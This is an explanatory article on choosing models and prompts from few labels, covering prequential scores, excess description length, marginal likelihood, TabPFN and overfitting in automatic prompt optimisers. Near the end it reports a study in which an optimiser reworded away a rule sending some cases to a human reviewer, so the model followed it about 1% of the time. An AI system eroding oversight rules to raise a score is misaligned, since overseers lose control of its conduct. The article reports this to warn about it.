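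Sometimes the order of the examples has meaning, and shuffling would destroy it. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) predicted where 37 million photographs were taken, in the order they appeared. Their system predicted the locations of each group of photographs before learning from that group, and it could also draw on recent examples. Its average accuracy was 67% when it learned from scratch, compared with 37% for an earlier method. The running score suits this task because the system always has to predict what comes next.

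A running score is also less distorted by duplicates. If a collection contains three copies of every photograph, most images in a random test set will also appear in the training set, so a network that only memorises will score well. Bornschein and colleagues point out that in prequential coding, the network has to predict the first copy before it has seen the others.

Retraining after every label takes too much computation for large collections, so researchers often retrain at a few points and use each network to predict the next block of labels. The 2021 study used about six points, with each block larger than the last. Suppose someone with 32 labels retrains after 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last network predicts labels 17 to 32, so half of the predictions depend on a single training run. The total also doesn't measure how well a candidate would do after training on more than 16 labels. Retraining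 after every label would take 31 runs, which is often practical for a small network.

Another option is to keep training the same network as labels arrive and repeatedly revisit earlier ones. In the 2022 study, this usually gave the shortest descriptions for a given amount of computation. But on CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch worked better when a large amount of computation was available. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that a network already trained on part of the data generalises less well after further training than one that starts from scratch. Anyone who plans to train the final network from scratch is therefore safer scoring the candidates that way too.

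### How much a network has learned

Part of the prequential total comes from uncertainty that remains even after training. Donoway and colleagues subtract this part to get the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The first term adds up the log loss on each label before the network trains on it. In the second, $\theta^*$ is the final weights, possibly after many passes through the data, and $L_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the average log loss on held-out examples. EDL measures how much the network has learned from the labels that helps it predict new ones. For random labels it is zero on average, because they contain nothing that helps predict new labels.

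The aim is to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability a model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Two cases adapted from the paper show the difference. In the first, a model can already answer 100 yes/no questions but has no information about whether 0 or 1 means "yes". The first label takes 1 bit to encode and reveals which is which, so every later prediction is correct and certain. The test loss is zero, and EDL is 1 bit however many labels follow.

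In the second case, the model has learned none of the answers beforehand. Each example is drawn at random from the same 100 questions, and its label adds 1 bit to the total the first time the question appears and nothing afterwards. After ten labels, the total averages 9.56 bits and the test loss is still 0.904 bits, so EDL is $9.56-10\times0.904=0.52$ bits.

| Training labels | EDL, eliciting | Per label | EDL, teaching | Per label |
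|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 27 bits | 0.27 |
| 500 | 1 bit | 0.002 | 96 bits | 0.19 |

A low EDL alone does not show that a model already had an ability. After ten labels, EDL is lower for the model being taught a new ability than for the one whose existing ability is being elicited, but only because the first model has learned so little. Comparing EDL with the improvement in test loss, and tracking how EDL per label changes, is more informative. In these examples, EDL per label falls steadily when training elicits an ability but rises at first when training teaches one.

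*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar patterns in several families of language models. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance, and eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This matters for safety evaluations because a dangerous ability that a model already has may be easy to elicit even if ordinary testing doesn't reveal it.

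Measuring EDL requires held-out labels, and the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by $n$. Suppose someone has 50 training labels and 20 held-out ones, and the loss on each held-out example has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits. The estimated test loss then has a standard error of 0.18 bits, which adds about 9 bits of uncertainty to EDL. That is far too much to detect the 1 bit in the first example. EDL is also a poor criterion for choosing a network, because it is zero both for a network that predicted perfectly from the start and for one that learned nothing.

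### Early learning or final accuracy

The prequential total is a good score for a network that must repeatedly learn from few labels. For example, a company might set up a new classifier for each customer and use it from the first day, while labels are still arriving. Mistakes made after three labels then matter as much as mistakes made after thirty. The total is also useful for identifying relevant inputs, if there are enough labels to distinguish real differences from chance.

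Cross-validation is more relevant for someone who will train a network only once, on all fifty labels, as it was with the ten answers. Leaving out the early predictions, as Fong and Holmes propose, also helps, but scoring only the last 25 of 50 labels makes the average loss about 40% noisier. Plotting the running difference in loss between two candidates is worthwhile before choosing the one with the lower total. If its lead came from the first five labels and has been shrinking since, the other network may well be the better choice for long-term use.

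## Choosing a neural network by marginal likelihood

A prequential score requires retraining a network as labels arrive, but the usual approximation to the marginal likelihood, or evidence, needs only one training run on all the labels. With fifty labels, five-fold cross-validation trains each network on forty, while the evidence uses a network trained on all fifty. The evidence also varies smoothly with many settings, so gradient-based methods can adjust thousands of them at once. Cross-validation would need new training runs for every combination.

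### The cost of flexibility

As with the ten answers, averaging over the prior penalises flexibility. For a model with one weight, the evidence is roughly

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\hat w)\times\frac{\text{posterior width}}{\text{prior width}},$$

where $\hat w$ is the best-fitting weight and the widths are the ranges of plausible values after and before seeing the labels. The fraction is called the Occam factor. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, illustrate the idea with points on a straight line through the origin. One model multiplies the input by a single weight, and the other adds 99 higher powers of the input, each with its own weight. Both can fit the points, but random weights in the second model almost never produce a straight line, so its evidence is much lower.

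If the prior allows a weight a range of 10 and the labels narrow it to 0.5, this lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of 20, or 3.0 nats. Twelve such weights reduce it by 36 nats. Guessing fifty yes/no labels at random gives a log likelihood of −34.7 nats, so a network with twelve such weights would score worse than guessing even if it predicted every label perfectly. Large networks can still have a reasonable marginal likelihood because fifty labels leave most of their weights about as uncertain as before, and a weight whose range doesn't narrow adds no penalty.

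### Laplace's method

Nobody can compute the exact average over all the weights of a large network. Laplace's method finds the peak $\hat w$ of the likelihood times the prior, measures how sharply it falls away on each side, and replaces it with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. For $P$ weights, this gives

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\hat w)+\log\pi(\hat w)+\frac P2\log 2\pi-\frac12\log\det H.$$

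Here $H$ is the Hessian, a $P\times P$ matrix that describes the curvature at the peak. A sharper peak gives $H$ a larger determinant, which lowers the evidence. For the prompt that answered seven of ten questions correctly, with a uniform prior, the method estimates the evidence as 0.00081, while the exact value is 0.00076.

In 1992, MacKay proposed using this method to choose neural networks, but the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Immer, Bauer and colleagues made the method practical in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) by building an approximate Hessian from first derivatives. For large data sets, they also ignored interactions between layers and compressed each layer's part of the Hessian into two smaller matrices.

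With few labels, that compression is unnecessary, because an algebraic identity replaces the large determinant with the determinant of a smaller matrix. This matrix has as many rows as the number of labels times the number of network outputs. For fifty yes/no labels and a single output, it is 50 by 50, however large the network is.

Immer and colleagues alternated between training the weights and adjusting continuous settings, such as each layer's prior variance, to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. They then used this estimate to compare the trained architectures. Among about 40 networks per data set, those with a higher estimate tended to have higher test accuracy. The method did as well as cross-validation or better on standard regression and image tasks.

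### A prior that is too wide

Lotfi and colleagues showed that this agreement can fail. One cause is the prior, as in Fong and Holmes's regression. Suppose ten measurements have a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the mean has a normal prior centred on zero. Raising the prior's variance from 10 to 1,000 changes the predicted next value by about 1% but lowers the evidence by roughly a factor of ten.

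The effect was large enough to reverse rankings of neural networks. Following the set-up of Immer and colleagues, Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fixed the prior precision (the inverse of the prior variance) at values from 100 to below 0.001. The prior precision had little effect on test accuracy. At a precision of 100, networks with higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate, but the correlation became increasingly negative as the precision fell. At low precision, choosing the network with the highest marginal likelihood would therefore tend to select a less accurate one.

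The formula suggests why. Lowering the prior precision from 100 to 0.001 reduces the log marginal likelihood by $\tfrac12\log 100{,}000=5.8$ nats for each direction in weight space that the labels determine well, even if no prediction changes. A network with a thousand more such directions than another therefore loses 5,800 nats more.

Tuning a separate precision for each layer by maximising the evidence made the correlation positive. With a single tuned precision for the whole network, the correlation stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks and was positive only when the comparison included residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory doesn't specify how many precisions to tune, and that tuning a separate prior for every weight would break the correlation again.

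### An integral with many peaks

Laplace's method can also give the wrong answer for a good prior. In another example from Lotfi and colleagues, a model predicts $\sin(w)$, where $w$ has a uniform prior between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Adding $2\pi$ to $w$ doesn't change the prediction, so a wider prior includes more equally good values, and the true evidence stays roughly constant. Laplace's method counts only one peak, so its estimate halves each time $\alpha$ doubles.

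The posterior over a neural network's weights has many peaks too. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the predictions. The results for the 25 classifiers therefore combine the effect of the prior with errors in the approximation. Most of the other experiments by Lotfi and colleagues used exact evidence, so the approximation can't explain all of the disagreement.

### Testing a hypothesis is not the same as predicting

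The clearest exact example is a regression with 100 points. Lotfi and colleagues summed sine and cosine waves of orders one to nine, with coefficients of typical size $1/d^2$ at order $d$, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One candidate model used all nine orders and the other used only the first three. Both had a prior standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient.

The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-order model and 28.9 for the nine-order model, a Bayes factor of more than ten billion to one in favour of the three-order model. Yet the nine-order model fitted the true curve much better. It had been predicting new points better since about the 50th data point, but its evidence didn't overtake the three-order model's until the 297th.

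The evidence ranked the two priors correctly. The nine-order prior wrongly implied that fast waves would be as strong as slow ones. When Lotfi and colleagues gave that model the correct prior, its evidence was comparable to the simpler model's and it predicted well with both small and large samples. But people who choose a network usually want to know how well it will predict after training, and they rarely know the correct prior.

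With fewer than fifty points, the model with the higher evidence did predict better. This problem may therefore be less serious with thirty labels than with two hundred, although the crossing point will vary by task.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) connected Bayesian model selection with training speed, since a model that learns quickly soon has low losses. Lotfi and colleagues showed that faster learners do not always have higher evidence. In their counterexample, one model needed fewer examples to predict well but had lower evidence because its first few predictions were so poor.

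### Discarding the first predictions

Lotfi and colleagues proposed the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It leaves out the first $m$ terms of the prequential sum, much as Fong and Holmes had suggested:

$$\log p(y_{m+1},\dots,y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_m)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

In the wave example, with $m=85$ and an average over 200 orders, the nine-order model scored higher than the simpler model. The paper gives their scores as 28.9 and 11.5. The 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the full log evidence, and even someone who knew the true curve would expect to score only about 14 on the remaining points.

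A smaller example shows the remedy's effect. Suppose ten measurements average 0.8, again with a known standard deviation of 1. One hypothesis is that the true mean is exactly zero, and the other is that it is unknown, with a normal prior centred on zero. The table shows the log-score advantage of the unknown mean, assuming that the discarded measurements also average 0.8.

| Predictions discarded | Prior standard deviation 10 | Prior standard deviation 100 |
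|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | −2.56 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The full evidence favours a mean of zero, more strongly when the prior is wider. Discarding a single prediction reverses the result and makes the prior's width almost irrelevant. One measurement is enough to remove most of the prior's influence here because only one quantity is unknown. A network with ten quantities to learn could need ten labels before its prior's influence faded.

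Discarding more predictions also leaves less evidence. In this example, chance changes the advantage by about 0.8 nats per measurement, or 1.8 nats over five, which exceeds the remaining lead of 1.25 at $m=5$. Averaging over orders also takes a lot of computation, because there are 252 ways to choose five labels from ten, and a network would need a new Laplace fit for each. Lotfi and colleagues found that larger values of $m$ generally worked better, and often set $m$ to 80% or 90% of the labels. With ten labels, 90% leaves one prediction, which is leave-one-out cross-validation. Fixing $m$ beforehand is also important, because trying several values is another form of selection.

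For the 25 image classifiers, the conditional score was positively correlated with test accuracy at every prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions until Lotfi and colleagues corrected the networks' overconfidence. To compute the score, they trained on 80% of the training images, used 5% to adjust the approximation, and scored predictions on the remaining 15%. An ordinary validation loss did about as well when they computed it from the same kind of averaged predictions. The conditional score therefore fixed the ranking but required a validation split, and the main attraction of the evidence was that it didn't need one.

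A predictive score still requires a choice of loss. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, describe data in which 80% of values come from a narrow bell curve around zero and 20% from a curve ten times as wide. Leave-one-out log loss can favour a heavy-tailed model centred on 3 over the narrow curve, because the heavy-tailed model gives rare extreme values more probability. The paper's alternative limits how much any one observation can affect the score, which may be useful when a single badly predicted label could decide the comparison.

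### Underfitting and overfitting

Maximising the evidence to set hyperparameters can cause underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues showed this with Gaussian processes, models that put a prior directly on curves. They generated 100 data sets from curves with a length scale of 4, where a larger length scale means a smoother curve. Maximising the evidence consistently produced curves that were too smooth, particularly with fewer than 20 points. The conditional score had almost the same bias.

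The conditional score did help in a second experiment, which had 50 points and a model that assumed twice the true noise. The marginal likelihood was highest for a kernel setting near zero, where predictions on test data were worst. With $m=45$, the conditional score followed test performance much more closely.

Maximising the evidence can overfit when the hyperparameters are flexible enough to adapt the prior to the labels. In one experiment, researchers used a small neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the evidence on 50 points. The model fitted those points but made confident, wrong predictions outside their range. In the extreme case, a prior chosen after seeing ten labels could put all its weight on a network that reproduces them. Its evidence would be 1, whatever the network predicted for an eleventh example.

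The most practical tests used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before passing them to a Gaussian process, and all the network's weights are treated as hyperparameters. On standard regression tasks with 100 to 700 training examples, maximising the conditional score gave lower test error than maximising the marginal likelihood when there were few examples, and the gap closed as the number of examples grew.

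Results on transfer between tasks were less consistent. For classifiers trained on one collection of handwritten characters and tested on another, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with a second, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third. The error in estimating head angles fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel, but the reported uncertainty of the 0.066 figure was 0.08.

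### Replies to the critique

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) accepts the counterexample about training speed but defends the evidence as a selection criterion. It points out that high evidence also implies guarantees on new data through PAC-Bayes bounds, and considers the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues respond that these guarantees require a prior fixed before anyone sees the labels, so they don't cover a prior tuned by maximising the evidence.

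The ICLR blog post *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"* questions how useful the conditional score is in deep learning. As with the full prequential total, the worse network can still get the higher conditional score if the better one overtakes it only near the end of the data.

The critique applies most strongly to using marginal likelihood to choose among large networks with arbitrary priors, and less to choosing from a short list of candidates whose priors someone has thought about and fixed in advance. A simple check is to make each prior ten times wider. If the top-ranked candidate changes but the predictions hardly do, the labels don't determine the choice.

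### Learning the selection rule from simulations

Simulation can remove the need to compute the evidence integral. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, trained a network to choose between statistical models. They repeatedly picked a model at random, drew its parameters from a prior, simulated a data set, and trained the network to identify which model had produced it. Under log loss, the best possible network outputs the exact posterior probability of each model.

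One test compared two mixtures of the same two components. The first fixed the mixing probability at one half, and the second treated it as unknown, with a uniform prior. It is clear from the data which component each observation came from, so only the number from each component matters. This is the same problem as comparing "guessing" with "unknown accuracy" for a prompt, but with 35 answers instead of ten. Li and Yang trained their rule on 200,000 simulated data sets. It chose the correct model more often than BIC at $n=35$ and performed similarly to BIC at $n=1{,}000$.

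The exact Bayesian rule and BIC disagree at $n=35$ only when the number of right answers is 12 or 23. At 23, the Bayes factor is 1.14 in favour of unknown accuracy, while BIC narrowly favours guessing. By exact calculation, the Bayesian rule's advantage in accuracy is just under 5 points at the most favourable mixing probability, and only 0.35 points on average over the simulated tasks.

A learned rule is more useful when no exact formula exists, but it still has the earlier problems. Its prior is now built into the simulator, and an imperfectly trained network will give imperfect probabilities. The rule also learns to identify the model that generated the data, which may not be the one that predicts best after training.

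### TabPFN and small tables

TabPFN applies the same idea directly to prediction. It is a transformer trained on a huge number of simulated tables. Given a new table with labelled and unlabelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Its predictions approximate an average over the processes that could have generated the table. It uses a learned prior instead of tuning hyperparameters, so all the labels can go into the input.

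According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on version 3, models of this kind have replaced gradient-boosted trees, long the default choice for tables, as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets, with an average gain of 0.015 in ROC AUC. The relative gain tended to shrink as tables grew, although the largest relative gain was on a table with 100,000 rows.

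Results on medical data were more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes data set, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost, and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart disease data set. The reported uncertainties were 0.02 to 0.04, so neither lead is clear. On two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU, TabPFN-3 trailed XGBoost by about 0.03, with uncertainties of 0.01 or less.

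An untuned model can match tuned rivals. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that TabPFN-2.6 had an error of 0.228 on the "kick" data set without tuning. The best competitors reached 0.230 after tuning and combining several models, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. Learned priors may also help with tuning other models, since *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they improve hyperparameter optimisation on tabular data.

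The tables in these comparisons generally have hundreds of rows or more, so the comparisons don't show how large the advantage is with thirty rows. But TabPFN is easy to check on a table that small, because leave-one-out cross-validation needs only thirty runs of the model and no retraining. The check would show whether the simulated tables were a reasonable prior for the real one, though with only thirty labels the margin of error is wide.

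## Searching many prompts against a small validation set

Most of the comparisons so far started from a fixed list of candidates. An automatic prompt optimiser generates its own candidates, and the scores of earlier prompts influence later ones. Someone choosing by hand might compare a dozen prompts, but an optimiser can easily try more than a hundred on the same few labelled examples.

### One round of an optimiser

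Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, built a fairly simple optimiser from two language models. One model, the solver, does the task, and the other rewrites the solver's prompt. A round works as follows:

1. The solver answers a set of feedback examples and a set of validation examples with the current prompt.
2. The rewriting model reads questions, answers and correct labels, looks for patterns in the errors and edits the prompt.
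3. The solver answers both sets again with the new prompt.
4. The tool lists the questions that the edit fixed and the ones it broke, and the rewriting model sees this list in the next round.

Each round, the tool continues from the latest prompt, even if the score has fallen. After at most three rounds, it normally returns the edited prompt with the best validation score. Other optimisers continue from prompts that scored well. SPLICE, from the paper of the same name by Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), might keep four prompts, request three edits of each, score the twelve new prompts on the validation set, and choose the next four from all sixteen. GEPA, a popular optimiser that several of the studies below use or adapt, keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on at least some examples.

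### How a search inflates its own scores

Selection optimism grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts if the list is fixed in advance. It can grow much faster if each new prompt depends on the scores of earlier ones.

An extreme example shows how much more a search can overfit when each candidate builds on earlier scores. Suppose we have 30 yes/no validation questions and a system that guesses, so its accuracy on new questions is 50%. If we score 31 such guessers and keep the best, its validation accuracy is 69% on average. Suppose we instead start with one guesser and flip its answer to one validation question at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score. After trying all 30 flips, we have also scored 31 candidates, but validation accuracy is 100%, while accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

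Real edits are far less precise, because a change of wording affects many answers at once, but the mechanism is similar. If a prompt scores well because it happens to suit these 30 questions, its edited versions will give mostly the same answers and keep most of that advantage. The next round then favours edits that happen to suit the questions even better. Reporting only the finalists hides this. Acharya and colleagues point out that if a search scores many equally good prompts and keeps a few, the largest error among those kept depends on how many it scored.

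The danger is greater if the rewriting model can read the questions later used to evaluate its work. In a diagnostic experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the rewriting model the test examples as feedback. Test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. SPLICE's rewriting model sees only the validation scores, never the examples, which reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

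### Measured gaps between validation and test

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimised a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Two of the optimised versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, one of them scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original scored 53.3%. The better version was right on every example the worse one got right, plus ten more. At that rate, a set of 24 examples would include two of these on average, but 12% of the time it would include none and the two versions would tie.

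The better version correctly answered seven questions that the original got wrong, and missed none that the original got right. The p-value for this difference is 0.016, or about 0.11 after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tested. Repeated runs of the original also varied by about 3.3 points. But on a second set of 120 examples, the better version gained 5 points, with a p-value of 0.03. If Ji chose it before using the second set, this result needs no correction for the other six alternatives and is stronger evidence that the rewrite helped.

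Mitra and Mahmud report 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. The validation sets had 14 to 32 examples and the test sets 30 to 66. On average, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. On a legal task with 25 validation examples, validation accuracy rose by 12 points with one solver and 20 with another, but test accuracy fell by 2 points with the first and rose by 2 with the second.

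Selection can explain only part of this gap. No run had more than three new prompts to choose from, and eight runs returned the last prompt regardless of its score. From the second round on, the rewriting model had also seen the validation questions. The average gap of 2.7 points is itself uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if edits changed as many verdicts on validation as on test.

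The loss was larger in three SPLICE runs on SST-5, a task of rating snippets of film reviews on a five-point scale. The winning prompts averaged 59.9% on 300 validation examples and 56.3% on test, while the starting prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The search gained 5.9 points on validation and 0.1 on test. Each run scored up to about 150 prompts. If that many prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of one half, the normal approximation predicts that the winner's validation score would overstate its true accuracy by 5.4 points, so luck alone could account for nearly all of the validation gain.

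SPLICE scores 59.2% on this task in the paper's main comparison, against 44.6% for the published baseline prompt. The starting prompt in the three runs already scored 56.2%, so if the main comparison used a similar one, much of that lead came from the starting prompt rather than the search.

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, looked for one prompt that would help a model adapt to many different people. The prompt told the model how to summarise a user's past choices, and the model used the summary to predict how that user would categorise a news article. They trained on 40 users, validated on 30 and tested on 200 others. Across nine variants of the experiment, validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 9 points on average. The variant with the best validation score (87.2%) scored 75.5% on test, the median of the nine. The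 rank correlation between the two scores was 0.47, which is not significant with nine variants. The evolved prompt did not beat the handwritten one it started from (76.5% against 77.5%).

Byrne and colleagues attribute the 9-point gap to overfitting to the 30 users, but some of it probably has another cause. The validation questions came from users' own histories and the test questions from the benchmark, so the validation questions may have been easier. That would also explain why the gap was similar for every variant, between 8 and 12 points. The comparison with the handwritten prompt is stronger evidence that the search achieved nothing, because both prompts were scored on the same test questions.

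### When searching still pays

Some searches clearly work. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) started from deliberately bad prompts, such as one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. Each of its seven tasks had 70 training, 30 validation and 500 test examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average test accuracy rose from 31% to 71% with GEPA and to 75% with ESPO, the paper's own optimiser. Luck on 30 labels can't produce a gain of 40 points on 500 new examples. Mitra and Mahmud's tool also made large gains on some tasks. On one instruction-following task, it fixed 12 of 42 test examples and broke two.

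The most important factor is how much the candidates' true accuracies differ. The table gives the winner's lead over the average candidate. It assumes 30 labels, prompts that average 70% accuracy, normally distributed true accuracies and errors, and a correlation of one half between errors.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Prompts scored | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 7 points | 0.7 points |
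| 2 points | 50 | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 points | 5 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 50 | 26 points | 19 points |

An apparent lead of 14 points can be mostly real or almost entirely luck. A search that starts from a broken prompt probably falls in the lower half of the table, while one that refines a good prompt for a strong model probably falls in the upper half. SPLICE's runs on SST-5 look like an example of the second kind.

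Testing more candidates also gives the winner a larger real lead, even though it makes the winner's score more misleading. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found some evidence of this. They used 30 training and 50 validation questions per task and ran ten rounds of prompt edits with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their main experiments, keeping only edits that improved the validation score gave no significant benefit over accepting every edit. But they had only five runs per setting with validation, so they could have detected only a large effect.

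Melcer and colleagues then took one set-up in which validation had seemed to help a great deal, on logic puzzles about who is lying, and reran it with more trials. Validating one new prompt per round was not significantly better than accepting every edit without a check (p = 0.44), but validating five was (p = 0.0014), and results tended to improve with the number of prompts. They conclude that validation helped there mainly by finding good prompts among many, and less by blocking bad edits. This evidence comes from one task, which they picked because the effect had been large, but the new runs reproduced the effect.

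### What the winning edits contain

The same study suggests that optimisers learn little from individual examples. Training on deliberately wrong labels caused no significant loss in test accuracy on any of the three tasks, though leaving the labels out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles. The edits were mostly general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short.

One of the best prompts stated that the puzzles always have a definite answer. This is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct, but it raised accuracy because the model answered "unknown" far too often.

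An optimiser will also remove a correct instruction if it lowers the score. Acharya and colleagues added a rule to the film-review task that told the model to send any snippet containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer. The rule applied to 26% of examples, and following it earned no credit in the validation score. When the optimiser could edit the rule, the final prompts scored about 10 points higher on validation than when it couldn't, but about 17 points lower on 2,210 test examples marked according to the rule. Telling the optimiser not to edit the rule didn't help. It still reworded the rule in 73% of candidates, and with the final prompts, the model followed the rule about 1% of the time.

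Locking the text of the rule worked better, but the model still went from obeying it 96.5% of the time with the starting prompt to 66.8% after the optimiser changed the surrounding text. More validation labels of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Anyone who optimises a prompt containing safety rules needs a few labelled examples where those rules apply, scored to reward obeying them.

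### Voting over resampled labels

Liu and colleagues propose voting to make prompt selection more reliable. Their method, ESPO, ends with about ten candidate prompts and 30 validation examples. It samples 30 times from those examples at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out, and records which prompt scores best on that sample. It does this 20 times and returns the prompt with the most wins, breaking ties in favour of shorter prompts.

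These resamples contain no new labels. Let $v$ be the variance, on a single example, of the difference between two prompts' scores. If we average the difference over $B$ resamples of $n$ labels, the result has a variance of almost exactly

$$\frac{v}{n}+\frac{v}{nB}.$$

The first term comes from having only $n$ labels, and the second from resampling them. With 30 labels, the plain score difference between an 80% and a 70% prompt with correlated errors has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Using a single resample raises this to 11.2, and averaging over twenty lowers it to 8.1. Averaging over infinitely many would give 7.9, the same as the plain score difference.

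The paper's theoretical bound on selection error assumes that the truly best prompt wins more than half of the resamples. Under that assumption, the bound shrinks as the product of $n$ and $B$ grows, as if 20 resamples of 30 labels were as informative as 600 labels. But whether the assumption holds depends on the 30 labels. If another prompt does best on them by chance, more resamples make its selection more certain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the assumption for each data set.

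Their experiments can't settle the question either. On the tweet task, accuracy was 73.8% with one resample, 74.0% with ten and 74.8% with twenty or thirty, each with a margin of error of 3.8 points. In a separate comparison, adding the vote to the other two parts of ESPO raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.8%. Scoring without the vote (70.6%) is nearly the same set-up as voting with one resample (73.8%), except that a single resample should if anything be noisier than the plain score. The 3-point difference between them therefore suggests how much results vary from run to run.

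Voting can also pick a worse prompt than the plain score would. Suppose four near-copies of a strong prompt win 65% of the resamples between them, about 16% each, while a weaker prompt with different errors wins the other 35%. The weaker prompt then gets the most votes. Optimisers produce many near-copies, so this could happen fairly often.

Resampling is still useful as a warning. If the leader wins only eight of twenty resamples, the labels don't clearly show that it is best, and a shorter prompt or the starting prompt may be the better choice. For a list of prompts fixed in advance, picking a winner on each resample and scoring it on the examples left out, about 11 of the 30, also removes much of the optimism from the estimate. This doesn't work for prompts written by an optimiser, because their wording already depends on the scores from all 30 labels.

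### Evaluation budgets and shorter lists

Another approach is to use more evaluations where the comparison is close. TRIPLE, a 2024 method that Liu and colleagues discuss, does this by dropping weak prompts early and giving the remaining ones more evaluations. This saves model calls, which matters when each call is expensive, but it doesn't save labels. Once every remaining prompt has been tested on all 30 questions, further evaluations can only repeat those questions. Repeated runs average out randomness in the model's answers, like the 3.3 points that Ji measured, but not the luck of which questions are in the set.

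Matching the budget to the noise would require fresh labels. Acharya and colleagues calculated how many a search would need if it rescored its prompts on new examples every round. With four prompts and three edits of each, it would need 145 new examples per round for a 95% chance of losing no more than 20 points of true accuracy in that round. Limiting the loss to 1 point would take about 58,000.

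Validating fewer prompts takes less compute and makes the winner's score more believable, but it doesn't make the winner better. In the table above, going from 50 prompts to 5 roughly halves both the luck in the winner's score and its real lead. A better reason for a short list is that one can finish it before seeing any validation scores, so luck doesn't accumulate over rounds. With current models, this may lose little performance. Melcer and colleagues found that training accuracy after 100 rounds was similar to that after the first ten, and SPLICE's best scores rose most in the first two rounds.

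### Dividing 40 labels

Someone with 40 labels can use them for feedback to the optimiser, selection, and a final assessment. The table compares four ways of splitting them. The second column is the chance that the feedback examples include at least one case of a fault that affects a tenth of inputs. The third is the chance of choosing a prompt with 80% accuracy over one with 70%, again with correlated errors. The last is the standard error of the final accuracy estimate for an 80% prompt.

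| Feedback / selection / assessment | Fault appears in feedback | Better prompt chosen | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 / 0 | 65% | 90% | no estimate |
| 10 / 20 / 10 | 65% | 85% | 13 points |
| 20 / 10 / 10 | 88% | 76% | 13 points |
| 10 / 10 / 20 | 65% | 76% | 9 points |

The 10/20/10 split is a reasonable default. Feedback can get by with few labels, since optimisers seem to learn mostly general advice from them. The procedure is then:

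1. Divide the labels at random before writing any prompt, and lock away the ten for assessment.
2. Let the optimiser run for as many rounds as it likes on the ten feedback examples, and on unlabelled inputs if there are any.
3. Freeze a list of about five new prompts that look different from one another, and add the starting prompt.
4. Score all six on the 20 selection examples once, without returning the scores to the optimiser.
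5. Score the chosen prompt and the starting prompt on the ten assessment examples, then stop.

In the fourth step, chance alone can produce a sizeable lead. If all six prompts have a true accuracy of 80%, the best new one will beat the starting prompt by three or more questions about 25% of the time, and by four or more about 9% of the time. If the starting prompt has already worked well in use, it makes sense to require a lead of four, although this will reject many real improvements of 10 points. Someone with no particular reason to trust the starting prompt should take the top scorer.

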